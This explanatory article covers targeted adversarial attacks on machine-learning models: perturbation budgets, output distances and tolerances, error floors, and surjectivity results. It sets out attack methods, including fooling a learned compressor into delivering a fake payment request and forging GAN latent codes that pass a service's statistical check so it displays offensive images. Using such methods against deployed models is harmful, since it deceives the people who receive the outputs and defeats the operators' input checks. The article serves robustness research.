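# Adversarial attacks aimed at a target output: distance, tolerance and what counts as success

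## From a target class to a target output

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model's output wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added faint patterns to photographs and got AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, to label a series of them "ostrich". The changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise had made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong made it wrong every time.

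The model is a function f, the original input is x, and the attacker feeds the model x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. A norm measures the size of δ, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three norms in common use: L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any coordinate. They add that none matches human perception perfectly, so a small norm is only rough evidence that a change is invisible.

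In the white-box setting, which Carlini and Wagner assume, the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients. The attacker defines an attack loss, a differentiable quantity that falls as the output gets closer to the desired one. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel once, by ε, in that direction. Stronger methods take many small steps and keep the total change within the budget. Black-box attackers, who lack the weights, must use the model's outputs or a substitute model.

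An untargeted attack succeeds when the new label is anything but the original, while a targeted attack succeeds only when it is the one label the attacker chose beforehand. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) expresses both as a single condition, that the new label belongs to a set of acceptable labels. That set contains only the chosen label in the targeted case and every label but the original in the untargeted case. Attacks on a target output can be defined the same way, with a set of acceptable outputs.

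### A target class is a region

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score, so even a targeted attack can succeed with many different combinations of scores. Someone aiming for "ostrich" needs only to make the ostrich score the highest. The margin and the other scores don't matter, and the winning score can be quite low. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, shows a perturbed photograph of a Labrador retriever that a network labels a saluki with 27 per cent confidence, which still counts as a misclassification.

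The inputs that count as a success fill a region of input space that has volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, write F_j for the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to class j and V_j for the volume of F_j. An attack targeting class j must place x + δ in F_j. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the space of all images is a cube of volume 1. The classes divide this cube, and with 30 classes the average region takes up a thirtieth of it.

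Moving an image into a chosen class requires a larger perturbation than moving it out of its current class, though not enormously larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the perturbation needed for attacks to succeed on 90 per cent of images, using three image collections at four resolutions. Averaged over target classes, targeted attacks needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones. Because this error is squared, the typical change per pixel was only about 1.5 to 2 times as large. For the hardest target class, the ratio of mean squared errors reached 6.5.

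They also prove a bound on the extra cost. If an untargeted attack needs mean squared error γ, a targeted one needs at most γ times

(1 + 2√(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

where n is the number of input coordinates and V₀ is a volume that every class region reaches or exceeds. As n grows, the factor approaches 1. The proof requires the images of each class to spread fairly evenly over the cube, and the same paper's measurements show that real images bunch up instead, so the formula does not explain the ratios above. It does show where volume enters. As V₀ shrinks towards zero the logarithm grows without limit, and the bound stops bounding anything.

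### From a label to a whole picture

Now suppose the model returns an image. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a sender and a receiver who save bandwidth by sharing a learned compressor. The sender's encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the receiver's decoder builds a picture from that code. The attacker cannot access the channel between them but has a copy of the compressor. The attacker puts a perturbed picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender likes it and sends it. The receiver opens a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

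Here f is the encoder and decoder together, x is the kitten, and the target output t is the complete picture of the payment request. Demanding f(x + δ) = t would mean getting every value in t right at once, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 of them. The inputs that manage this usually have no volume, if any exist: a decoder that softens fine detail, for instance, cannot output a perfectly sharp page of text. Nor does the receiver need a perfect copy to be fooled. The attacker therefore replaces the equation with

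d(f(x + δ), t) ≤ τ

where the output distance d measures how far the model's output is from the target, and the tolerance τ is the largest distance that still counts as a success. The acceptable outputs now form a ball of radius τ around t. The volume comes back as well. If f is continuous and one input brings the output strictly inside the ball, then all inputs near enough to that one do the same.

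Kos and colleagues don't specify a value for τ. They suggest that an attacker who needs only one success can look through the results and keep the best. For attacks in bulk, they use a classifier to check whether the receiver's picture belongs to the class the attacker wanted, so the target is again a class rather than a specific output.

An attack can sometimes succeed even at zero tolerance, where the output must match the target exactly. A practical compressor rounds the latent code and packs it into a string of bits, so many pictures can share one string. Madden, Dorje and Li (2025), in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, altered source pictures until their bitstreams matched a target picture's in every bit, so that the receiver would decode the same output for both. On two of three learned compressors, this worked every time at the three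 strongest compression settings and never from the fifth setting up. The search had no distance budget and stopped at the first match. With one of those compressors, on photographs of faces, the altered pictures ended up at an average distance of 0.62 per pixel from their sources and 0.88 from the target, so the match required substantial changes to the source. A standard attack with a budget of 0.1 produced no matches.

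Exact matching was also brittle. When the graphics cards computed at slightly reduced precision, the attack loss fell as low as before, but the matches disappeared. These near misses failed a bit-for-bit comparison, though they might well have passed if judged on the picture that the receiver opens.

### Three optimisation problems

An attacker who has settled on d still has to decide what to hold fixed and what to minimise. There are three usual answers, all with the side condition that x + δ remains a valid input:

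- the smallest-perturbation problem: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to d(f(x + δ), t) ≤ τ
- the budget problem: minimise d(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- the weighted sum: minimise ‖δ‖ + C · d(f(x + δ), t)

Szegedy and colleagues started from the smallest-perturbation problem, with a required label in place of the tolerance. It was too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum and searched for a constant that gave the required label with little distortion. Kos and colleagues also use a weighted sum. In both papers the constant multiplies the size of the perturbation, so a larger value favours smaller changes to the input. Comparing constants across papers requires checking which term they multiply, because in Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, as *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes it, the constant multiplies the attack loss and a larger value puts more weight on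 reaching the target.

The three problems are often nearly interchangeable. Assion, Schlicht and colleagues write in *The Attack Generator* (2019) that, with a well-chosen constant, the weighted sum and the budget problem have similar and sometimes identical solutions. Szegedy and colleagues are more cautious. Their weighted sum would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the lowest point, but the loss of a neural network generally isn't convex.

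A made-up example with only three perturbations shows how the weighted sum can miss a solution to the other two problems. Doing nothing has size 0 and leaves an output distance of 10, a middling perturbation has size 6 and leaves a distance of 6, and a big one has size 10 and leaves a distance of 0. The middling perturbation solves the budget problem with a budget of 7 and the smallest-perturbation problem with a tolerance of 7. But no value of C makes it the minimum of the weighted sum, because C would have to be below 2/3 for it to beat the big perturbation and above 3/2 for it to beat doing nothing.

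The bigger practical difference is what an attacker has after a failed run. In the smallest-perturbation problem, a failed run yields no perturbation that qualifies. There may be none, because τ is below the error floor (the smallest distance to the target that the model can reach with any input), or the search may have got stuck. The attacker can't tell which from the result alone. Even a successful perturbation may be large enough to see, as Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) point out for classifiers in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*.

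In the budget problem, the perturbation stays within ε, and every run gives a final distance between the output and t to report. If this distance exceeds τ, the attack has failed, but the number is still useful because a reader who prefers a looser tolerance can apply it afterwards. The distance is only an upper limit on how close the attacker could have come. The reachable set, which is all the outputs the model can give for inputs within the budget, may contain an output nearer to t that the search missed.

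Minimizing a weighted sum likewise always produces a perturbation, but it controls neither the perturbation's size nor the remaining distance to the target. The usual remedy is to try many values of the constant C, but this search can also fail. The binary search in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a software library of attacks, looks for the smallest constant at which the attack works and gives up once the constant passes a preset limit. Kos and colleagues tried a range of constants for one of their attacks on photographs of street numbers and found none that worked. For target outputs, the budget problem is probably the most informative to report, because a failed attack still gives a distance to the target.

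### Regression has no natural margin

With a classifier, nobody has to choose a tolerance τ, because the model already sets the boundary between "kitten" and "ostrich". Regression models, which predict numbers instead of labels, have no such boundary. They include models that output a picture, a depth map or a steering angle. As Balda and colleagues write, "There is no natural margin in regression tasks." For untargeted attacks, they could work around this by pushing the output as far from the original as the budget allowed. The optimiser then needs no threshold, but anyone who wants to report a success rate still has to choose one.

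Zhang and colleagues wanted to report a success rate. In their illustration, an imperceptible perturbation moves a driving model's steering prediction from 0.1° to 21°, which looks like a success by any reasonable standard. To count successes over whole driving videos, they fixed four thresholds in advance, and at 3.5° their attack succeeded on 96.3 per cent of images. But the average steering error ranged from 29.2° on one of their three driving models to 3.54° on another. On the latter, the same attack would be judged very differently at a threshold of 3.5° than at 10°.

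Their threshold is the minimum distance the output must move from its original value, while a tolerance is the maximum distance it can end up from a target. An attack that pushes an angle from 0° to 30° therefore passes the 3.5° threshold but misses a target of 10° by 20°. Zhang and colleagues call their attack targeted, but they specify only a direction, such as a turn to the right, and accept any large enough angle. An attacker with a target output has to choose τ based on something outside the model, either what people notice or what the output is for.

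### Static, dynamic and confusing targets

The attacker also has to choose a target. Assion and colleagues sort targets by how they depend on the input. Their examples come from models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A static target is the same output for every input, such as a street without pedestrians or cars. A dynamic target is the model's own output with something removed, such as the pedestrians, and the rest left unchanged. A confusing target keeps everything in the scene but changes the position or size of something, for example by shrinking a pedestrian so that they seem farther away.

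A static target only requires picking one output. To build a dynamic target, Metzen and colleagues run the model on the clean picture and give each pixel labelled as pedestrian the label of the nearest pixel outside that class. Assion and colleagues build on this method, but in their own experiment they relabel neighbouring pixels as pedestrian to make the pedestrian larger.

In the compressor scenario, the payment request is a static target, and any kitten picture can serve as the carrier. If the attacker wants the receiver to get the sender's own photograph with one person missing, the target is dynamic. If the attacker wants that person to stay in the photograph but appear farther away, it is a confusing target.

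The same τ can be strict for one of these targets and meaningless for another. The empty street is usually far from the clean output, so an attack has to change the output a lot to come within tolerance. A dynamic target is close to the clean output from the start. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1 per cent of the pixels and d is the share of pixels whose label differs from the target's. The clean output, which includes the pedestrian, is then already within 0.01 of the target, so with τ set at 0.02 an attack would count as successful even if it changed nothing.

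## Why the exact target usually cannot be reached

An attack can fail to reach its exact target output for several reasons. The perturbation budget ε may be too small. The model may build its outputs from a short list of numbers, so they cover only a small part of the space that contains the target, and the target itself may be out of reach. A lossy compressor would return a slightly different picture even if the attacker gave it the target itself. Some models add random noise, so the same input gives a different output on every run.

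Of these obstacles, only the budget gives way when the attacker accepts a more visible perturbation. The distance left after the best possible attack therefore has two parts:

smallest distance within the budget = error floor + shortfall from the budget

The error floor is the distance from the target that would remain even with the best possible input. The shortfall is the extra distance that remains because the budget ε keeps the attacker from reaching that input. As ε grows, the reachable set grows and the shortfall shrinks, but the error floor stays the same.

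### A linear example

Near the original input, a smooth model behaves almost like a linear one. Balda and colleagues use the approximation

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is a table with a row for each output coordinate and a column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input.

Suppose a model has two inputs and three outputs, and its Jacobian has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first output moves twice as far as the first input, the second output moves as far as the second input, and the third output doesn't change with either input. If the gap between the target and the clean output is (3, 1, 0.5), the attack starts at a distance of √(9 + 1 + 0.25) = 3.20 from the target.

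With an unlimited budget, the attacker picks δ = (1.5, 1). This closes the gap in the first two outputs and leaves 0.5 in the third, so the error floor is 0.5. But that perturbation has an L2 length of 1.80. With a budget of 1, the attacker has to minimise

(3 − 2δ₁)² + (1 − δ₂)² + 0.5² subject to δ₁² + δ₂² ≤ 1

The unlimited solution lies outside the circle of radius 1, so the best allowed perturbation lies on the circle. At that point the gradient of the squared distance must line up with δ, since otherwise the attacker could slide along the circle and get closer. Writing this out gives

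δ₁ = 6 / (4 + λ) and δ₂ = 1 / (1 + λ)

for some positive number λ, and δ has length 1 when λ is about 2.30. The perturbation is then (0.953, 0.303), which moves the output by (1.906, 0.303, 0) and leaves a gap of (1.094, 0.697, 0.5). The length of that gap is 1.39. The error floor accounts for 0.5 of this and the shortfall for the other 0.89.

Most of the budget goes to the first input because a change there moves the output twice as far. Shrinking the unlimited solution to length 1 would leave a distance of 1.49, and taking one full-budget step along the gradient would leave a distance of 1.42.

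| Budget (L2) | Smallest distance | Error floor | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1.81 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At a budget of 1, the reachable set is a filled ellipse, four units long and two wide, in a plane in three-dimensional space. A bigger budget enlarges the ellipse but keeps it in the same plane, and the target is half a unit above that plane. The attack is therefore impossible at any budget if the tolerance is 0.4. With a tolerance of 1, it becomes possible somewhere between a budget of 1 and a budget of 1.5.

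The gradient can't be used to tell whether the remaining distance is unavoidable. For the squared distance, it equals −2Jᵀ times the remaining gap, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian. Once the gap is (0, 0, 0.5), this product is zero, as it would be after a perfect match, so a gradient attack stops. With a real network, a zero gradient may instead mean that the search is stuck at a local minimum. Raising the budget until the distance stops falling therefore gives only an upper limit on the error floor.

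The experimenter usually cannot write out the Jacobian J and look for rows of zeros, because J is too large. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input. For colour pictures of 680 by 480 pixels, its Jacobian has close to a trillion entries. Attacks therefore compute the gradient of the loss without storing the full Jacobian.

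### When the budget rules an attack out

For a linearised classifier, a short formula tells the attacker whether the budget is too small. Let L be the margin, meaning the score of the current class minus the highest score of any other class, and let v be the gradient of the margin at x. An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero, and in the linear approximation the margin at x + δ is L + v·δ. Balda and colleagues show that no perturbation with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε can succeed if

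ε‖v‖_q < L, where q = p / (p − 1)

When the budget uses the L2 norm, q is also 2. When it uses L∞, q is 1, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. The proof uses duality between the two norms:

1. Over all perturbations of p-norm at most 1, the largest possible value of v·δ is, by definition, the dual norm of v. This dual norm is equal to ‖v‖_q.
2. A budget of ε multiplies that value by ε, and flipping the sign of δ flips the sign of the product. So v·δ can't go below −ε‖v‖_q.
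3. The margin after the attack is therefore at least L − ε‖v‖_q.
4. If that number is positive, the margin stays positive and the label doesn't change.

Suppose the margin is 2 and its gradient is (3, −1). Under L∞, the dual norm of the gradient is 3 + 1 = 4, so the attacker has to change at least one coordinate by more than 2/4 = 0.5. Under L2, the dual norm is √10, so the perturbation must be longer than 2/√10 ≈ 0.63. The fast gradient sign method takes the L∞ step that lowers the margin fastest.

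This formula has no error floor. As long as v isn't zero, some budget is large enough, because the attacker only has to push one number below zero. But to reach a target output, the attacker has to bring many numbers to particular values, and even a large budget can't change an output that no input affects.

A similar test does work for target outputs, but it can only rule attacks out. If g is the gap to the target and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a perturbation, then the output moves by at most ε‖J‖, and the distance left is at least ‖g‖ − ε‖J‖. In the linear example this gives 3.20 − 2 = 1.20, so no attack with a budget of 1 can meet a tolerance below 1.20. The smallest distance actually achievable is 1.39. The bound is lower because it is exact only when the whole gap lies in the direction where the model responds most strongly.

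Both tests apply to the linear approximation, and a real network can curve away from it within the budget. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for generative models, estimates a real network's reachable set by sampling, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of small cells it takes to cover the set. The budget may also be something other than a norm. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes tests in which a user could steer the language model Gemma3-4B only by correcting it from turn to turn. After five turns, most of the output range was still out of reach.

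### Outputs confined to a thin set

Two inputs can't control three outputs independently, even without the zero row in the linear example. Image generators have the same shortage of inputs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture, while a second network learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. The latent code might have 100 numbers, while a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072.

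Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the outputs of such a generator have zero volume in the space of all pictures if the latent code is shorter than the picture. The outputs lie in a countable collection of smooth surfaces, each with no more dimensions than the code, and these surfaces have no volume, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none. The lemma covers networks built from linear layers (with or without added constants) and common activation functions.

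Proving that the exact target usually cannot be reached takes more than counting the inputs, because a continuous function with one input can fill a two-dimensional area. A Peano curve, for example, is a continuous line that passes through every point of a square. The proof also has to use the fact that neural networks, unlike Peano curves, consist of smooth pieces.

An attack will therefore almost surely miss a target picked at random from a region with positive volume. But the lemma doesn't establish how far the nearest output is from the target. A long thread can wind through a room and pass within a centimetre of every point while occupying almost none of the space. An attacker with a reasonable tolerance needs to know the distance to the nearest output, which has to be measured by experiment.

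The shortage doesn't arise in ordinary image classifiers, which turn thousands of pixel values into a handful of class probabilities. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) describes ways to search for an input that produces a prescribed output, including a root-finding method based on the Jacobian. When there are far more input values than output values, the search usually has plenty of freedom, though activation functions can still make some outputs unreachable.

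### Forcing a generator outside its domain

*Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) measured how close a GAN can come to kinds of pictures that were not in its training data. In the paper's scenario, a web service runs a generator on latent codes that users submit, and an attacker wants the service to display offensive material. The attacker has a copy of the generator G and can choose the whole latent code z, because there is no original picture to preserve.

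The search starts from a random code and uses gradient descent to minimise

d(t, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where d is usually the mean squared error between the target and the generated picture, and ρ is a penalty on codes that look unusual. The service may check each code before running the generator, and reject any that don't look like random draws from the right distribution. To get past this check, the penalty compares the moments of the code with those of the distribution:

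ρ(z) = Σᵢ ωᵢ (μᵢ − mᵢ)²

Here μᵢ is the average of the i-th power under the genuine distribution, mᵢ is the average of the i-th powers of the numbers in z, and ωᵢ is a weight. For normally distributed codes, Pasquini and colleagues matched the first four moments.

They trained generators on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and on two collections of digits. The 128 targets came from elsewhere: handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes, and photographs of classes that CIFAR10 doesn't include. For the CIFAR10 generators with normally distributed codes, the average errors on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 were:

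| Latent dimension | Mean squared error without penalty | Mean squared error with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0089 | 0.0106 |
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0051 |
| 512 | 0.0027 | 0.0037 |

Without the penalty nothing limited the code, so the middle column estimates the lowest reachable error, or at least gives an upper limit on it. Taking square roots, the typical error per colour value falls from 9 per cent of the full range to 5 per cent as the code gets longer. The penalty acts as a soft budget and raises the squared error by 20 to 36 per cent.

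All the forged codes passed the service's check, a standard statistical test set to reject 5 per cent of genuine codes, so they passed more often than genuine codes should. A stricter service could perhaps look for codes whose moments match the expected values too closely.

Pasquini and colleagues say the generator can reproduce arbitrary pictures, which is fair if a visible resemblance is enough. They set no tolerance, and the averages don't show how many of the 128 pictures would meet any particular one. The results also depend heavily on the training data. Generators trained on ColorMNIST, which has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, failed to reproduce the targets at all. Even with 512 latent numbers, their error without the penalty was 0.026, nearly three times that of the CIFAR10 generator with only 100. Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the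 training pictures, because the error fell as the entropy of the training set rose. With only three training sets, this explanation is plausible but not established.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried generators that take a class label as a second input. When the service fixed the label, the attacks still worked, but with the penalty on, the CIFAR10 errors were more than twice as large as before. In further experiments, GANs built on the ResNet architecture were much harder to push out of their domain, even when trained on CIFAR10. The researchers suspect the architecture is the reason but don't test this. A test would be useful because a high error floor protects a model even against an attacker with no budget limit.

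### Reconstruction error and random outputs

For models that copy their input, the error floor is easy to bound from above. If f is a compressor and t is a picture, the attacker can run f on t and measure d(f(t), t), the ordinary reconstruction error. Since t is a valid input, the error floor can't be higher than this. It may be lower, because a compressor that blurs might turn a copy of t with exaggerated edges into something closer to t than f(t) is.

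Randomness in the model's output also limits how close an attack can get to the target. If the model adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its output, the expected mean squared error is the error of the average output plus σ². When σ is 0.05, an attack that gets the average exactly right still has an expected error of 0.0025, about the same as the error for the best CIFAR10 generator. With 3,072 coordinates, the noise averages out and the error is nearly the same on each run, so an attacker gains almost nothing by running the model repeatedly and keeping the best output.

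That changes if the random numbers alter the picture as a whole, as a new latent code does, because some draws may then give a picture much closer to the target than others do. An attacker who can choose the random numbers doesn't face this floor. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over many steps, come in both kinds. Early ones add fresh noise as they go, while many newer ones draw noise once at the start and then follow a deterministic rule.

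### Networks that can produce any output

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that many standard building blocks of modern networks are surjective, which seems to conflict with the claim that the exact target usually cannot be reached.

Their simplest theorem concerns layer normalisation, an operation LN that shifts and scales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread and then applies a trained adjustment. Its output can never be longer than some fixed length. A block with pre-layer normalisation feeds the normalised input to a function h and adds the original input to the result:

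g(x) = h(LN(x)) + x

The theorem is that g is surjective whenever h is continuous. The proof is short:

1. LN(x) stays inside a ball of fixed size and h is continuous, so h(LN(x)) is never longer than some number M.
2. To hit a target t, the attacker needs an x with x = t − h(LN(x)).
3. Call the right-hand side F(x). It is never longer than ‖t‖ + M, so F sends every point of a large enough ball to another point in the same ball.
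4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a ball to itself leaves at least one point where it is. For that point, x = F(x), and so g(x) = t.

The function x + 5 cos x shows the idea in one dimension. The cosine term stays between −5 and 5 while x ranges over all real numbers, so the sum takes every real value.

A chain of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to transformers, the networks behind most language models, when they work on lists of continuous vectors and use this normalisation in every layer. It also extends to diffusion models that follow a deterministic rule. For some other blocks, Jiang and Haghtalab prove a slightly weaker property, "almost always surjective", which allows exceptions for sets of parameter settings and outputs that have zero volume.

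Softmax attention, which mixes information between positions in a transformer, doesn't have even this property on its own. With two positions, the first output b₁ depends only on the first input, and a small b₁ requires a small first input. The second output b₂ is a weighted average of b₁ and a transformed copy of the second input. For some parameters, as the second input grows, the weight on that copy shrinks much faster than the copy grows, so a larger second input doesn't produce a larger b₂. Pairs with a small b₁ and a very large b₂ are therefore unreachable, and they fill a region of nonzero volume.

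Two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, can fail to be surjective for a simpler reason. If all the weights leading to one output are positive, that output is a sum of non-negative terms plus a constant, so it can't fall below the constant. A similar argument covers GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. These results show that a set of parameter settings with positive volume gives non-surjective networks, but they don't show that most settings do. If the signs were random, 20 weights would all be positive only about once in a million times, and real layers are much wider.

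If normalisation is the last operation, every output lies on a thin shell, so a target off the shell can't be reached. When a transformer feeds its first output vector back in to compute a second, the two vectors can't differ by more than a fixed amount, so no setting of the parameters makes this two-step process surjective.

The theorems don't contradict the experiments with GANs, because the theorems assume that the input can be any list of numbers, however large, and most also assume that input and output have the same number of coordinates. A GAN with 100 latent numbers and 3,072 outputs doesn't meet the second assumption, and an attacker with a perturbation budget can only use inputs near the original. In the proof for pre-layer normalisation, the input that produces the target t satisfies x = t − h(LN(x)), so it lies within M of t. If M is small, the attacker has to submit something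 close to the target, which may be far from the original input.

Even when a model is surjective, an attacker with a limited budget may be unable to reach the target. If the linear example had a third input that moved the third output at a rate of 0.01, the model would be surjective and the error floor would be zero. But closing the last gap of 0.5 would require changing the new input by 50, so an attacker with a budget of 1 would still be about 1.39 from the target. Jiang and Haghtalab make a related point about trained networks, where the output may respond so weakly in some directions that moving it that way takes very large or very unusual inputs.

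According to *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), computers' limited precision and the geometry of a transformer's internal representations also mean that it can produce only finitely many output sequences, whatever the prompt. For a fixed prompt length, the share of sequences that some prompt can produce falls exponentially with sequence length beyond a certain threshold. These results concern sequences of separate symbols, which an attacker can sometimes match exactly, whereas the surjectivity theorems concern continuous vectors.

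### More input coordinates

The theorem behind the bound of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues supports the idea that having more pixels to change helps an attacker get closer to a target class. Its proof shows why this doesn't carry over to target outputs.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half the cube. The share of points further than r from the region is at most e^(−πr²) in any number of dimensions. If the attacker is allowed a mean squared error of γ over n coordinates, then r² = nγ. For a fixed γ, the share of points that the attacker can't move into the region therefore falls exponentially as n grows.

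A target class usually fills less than half the cube. But if its volume is at least V₀, widening it by a radius proportional to √ln(1/V₀) makes it big enough for the same argument to apply. This added radius doesn't depend on n, so it adds almost nothing to the mean squared error when there are many coordinates.

The inputs that bring a model within tolerance of a target output have no such fixed minimum volume. For example, suppose a model returns its input unchanged and the tolerance allows a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per coordinate. The successful inputs then form a ball around t whose volume is less than e^(−0.88n), which is below 10^(−1,000) for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each added coordinate gives the attacker another value to change but also another to get right, so ln(1/V₀) grows in proportion to n. The extra mean squared error therefore no longer shrinks toward zero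 as pictures get larger.

Even for target classes, how much higher resolution helps the attacker depends on how one measures the perturbation. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the mean squared error that targeted attacks needed for a 90 per cent success rate against the most robust model fell from 0.00255 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.000097 at 400 by 400. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many coordinates, so the L2 length of the whole perturbation rose from about 5.6 to about 6.8. The mean squared error, which reflects the change per pixel, is probably closer to what a viewer notices.

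### Aiming at a reachable target

An attacker can avoid the error floor by choosing a target that the model is known to produce. With a compressor f, the attacker can run it on the target picture t and aim for the result f(t) instead of t. The input t produces this new target exactly, so the error floor is zero. The method also works for models whose output is a different kind of object from their input. To make a model produce a false depth map, for example, the attacker can run it on a photograph of another scene and use the resulting map as the target.

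Even when an attacker aims at a reachable output, the budget can keep the attack from getting there. In the linear example, the reachable output closest to the target differs from the clean output by (3, 1, 0). An attacker who aims at it starts at a distance of 3.16 and gets to 1.30 with a budget of 1, and to zero with a budget of 1.81. The budget also limited the bitstream attacks of Madden and colleagues, which aimed at the target picture's compressed code.

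Changing the target also changes the score without improving the attack. In the example, the best perturbation with a budget of 1 and the resulting output are the same for both targets, but the reported distance drops from 1.39 to 1.30. Anyone comparing two attacks should therefore check that both measure distance to the same target, either t or f(t).

For distances that obey the triangle inequality, the two are easy to relate:

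d(f(x + δ), t) ≤ d(f(x + δ), f(t)) + d(f(t), t)

If the attacker needs to be within τ of the original picture t and the reconstruction error is 0.5, it is enough to get within τ − 0.5 of the reconstruction f(t). When the reconstruction error is larger than τ, even a perfect match with f(t) fails, and the attacker has to look for another input whose output is closer to t. With a random model, f(t) changes from run to run, so the attacker can aim at the average of several outputs, but each run will still miss that average by the amount of the noise.

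## Choosing the distance and the tolerance

An attacker who can't match the target output exactly has to decide how close is close enough. The condition d(f(x + δ), t) ≤ τ requires choosing an output distance d and a tolerance τ. Changing either one can turn a failed attack into a successful one, even if the output stays the same.

### What the distance has to do

The distance d should mainly rank outputs the way the people involved would. In the compressor scenario, suppose one attack delivers the payment request with a faint grey tint, an error of 0.05 on every colour value. Another delivers it perfectly except for one wrong digit in the account number, which flips 30 pixels between black and white. The receiver might believe either picture, but the attacker gets paid only with the tinted one. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the straight-line distance from the target is 22.2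 for the tinted picture and 9.5 for the one with the wrong digit, so an attacker who used this distance to choose between them would choose the wrong digit.

The numbers should also be comparable across output sizes, so that a tolerance from one experiment means something in another.

Ideally, d also obeys the triangle inequality, because an attacker who aims at the reconstruction f(t) relies on it. Squared distances don't obey it. For three outputs at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Mean squared error has the same problem, which taking the square root fixes.

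Human judgements of similarity may not obey the triangle inequality either, so a measure that copied them perfectly might have to violate it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, point out that these judgements depend on context, as when people decide whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and may not form a distance.

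### Comparing outputs value by value

The usual default is ℓ2, the straight-line distance. Here it is beside three alternatives, for pictures with values from 0 to 1:

| Change to the picture | Sum of errors (L1) | ℓ2 | Largest error (L∞) | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on every pixel, 28×28 grey | 39.2 | 1.40 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Two pixels fully flipped, 28×28 grey | 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.051 |
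| 0.05 on every value, 64×64 colour | 614.4 | 5.54 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Under ℓ2, a faint haze and two wrong dots are almost the same distance from the target. Under ℓ1, the haze is about 20 times as far away as the dots, and ℓ∞ reverses that ratio. All three distances are mathematically valid, so choosing between them means judging which errors matter.

The haze's ℓ2 distance also grows with the size of the picture. The colour picture has 12,288 values, so with a tolerance of 2 the same haze passes on the small picture and fails on the large one. Dividing ℓ2 by the square root of the number of values gives the root mean square error, which removes this dependence on size but dilutes local errors. Two fully wrong values score 0.051 in the small picture and 0.013 in the large one, so a wrong digit in an account number counts for less on a larger page.

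*Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (Doersch, 2016) gives an example in which squared distance ranks the worse match as closer to the target. The target is a handwritten 2 on a grid of 28 by 28 pixels. An identical 2, moved down and to the right by half a pixel, has a squared distance of 0.2693 from it, while a malformed digit that isn't much like a 2 has a squared distance of only 0.0387. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the shifted copy therefore also accepts the malformed digit.

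### Why squared error rewards blur

Suppose the target contains a vertical white line, one pixel wide, on a black background, and the closest sharp line the attacker can get the model to draw within the budget is one pixel too far to the right. Two pixels in each row then have the wrong colour, so the squared error per row is 2. Drawing no line gives 1, and smearing the line over three columns at a third of its brightness gives (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.67. Minimising squared error therefore leads to the smear, though most people would probably think the misplaced sharp line looks more like the target.

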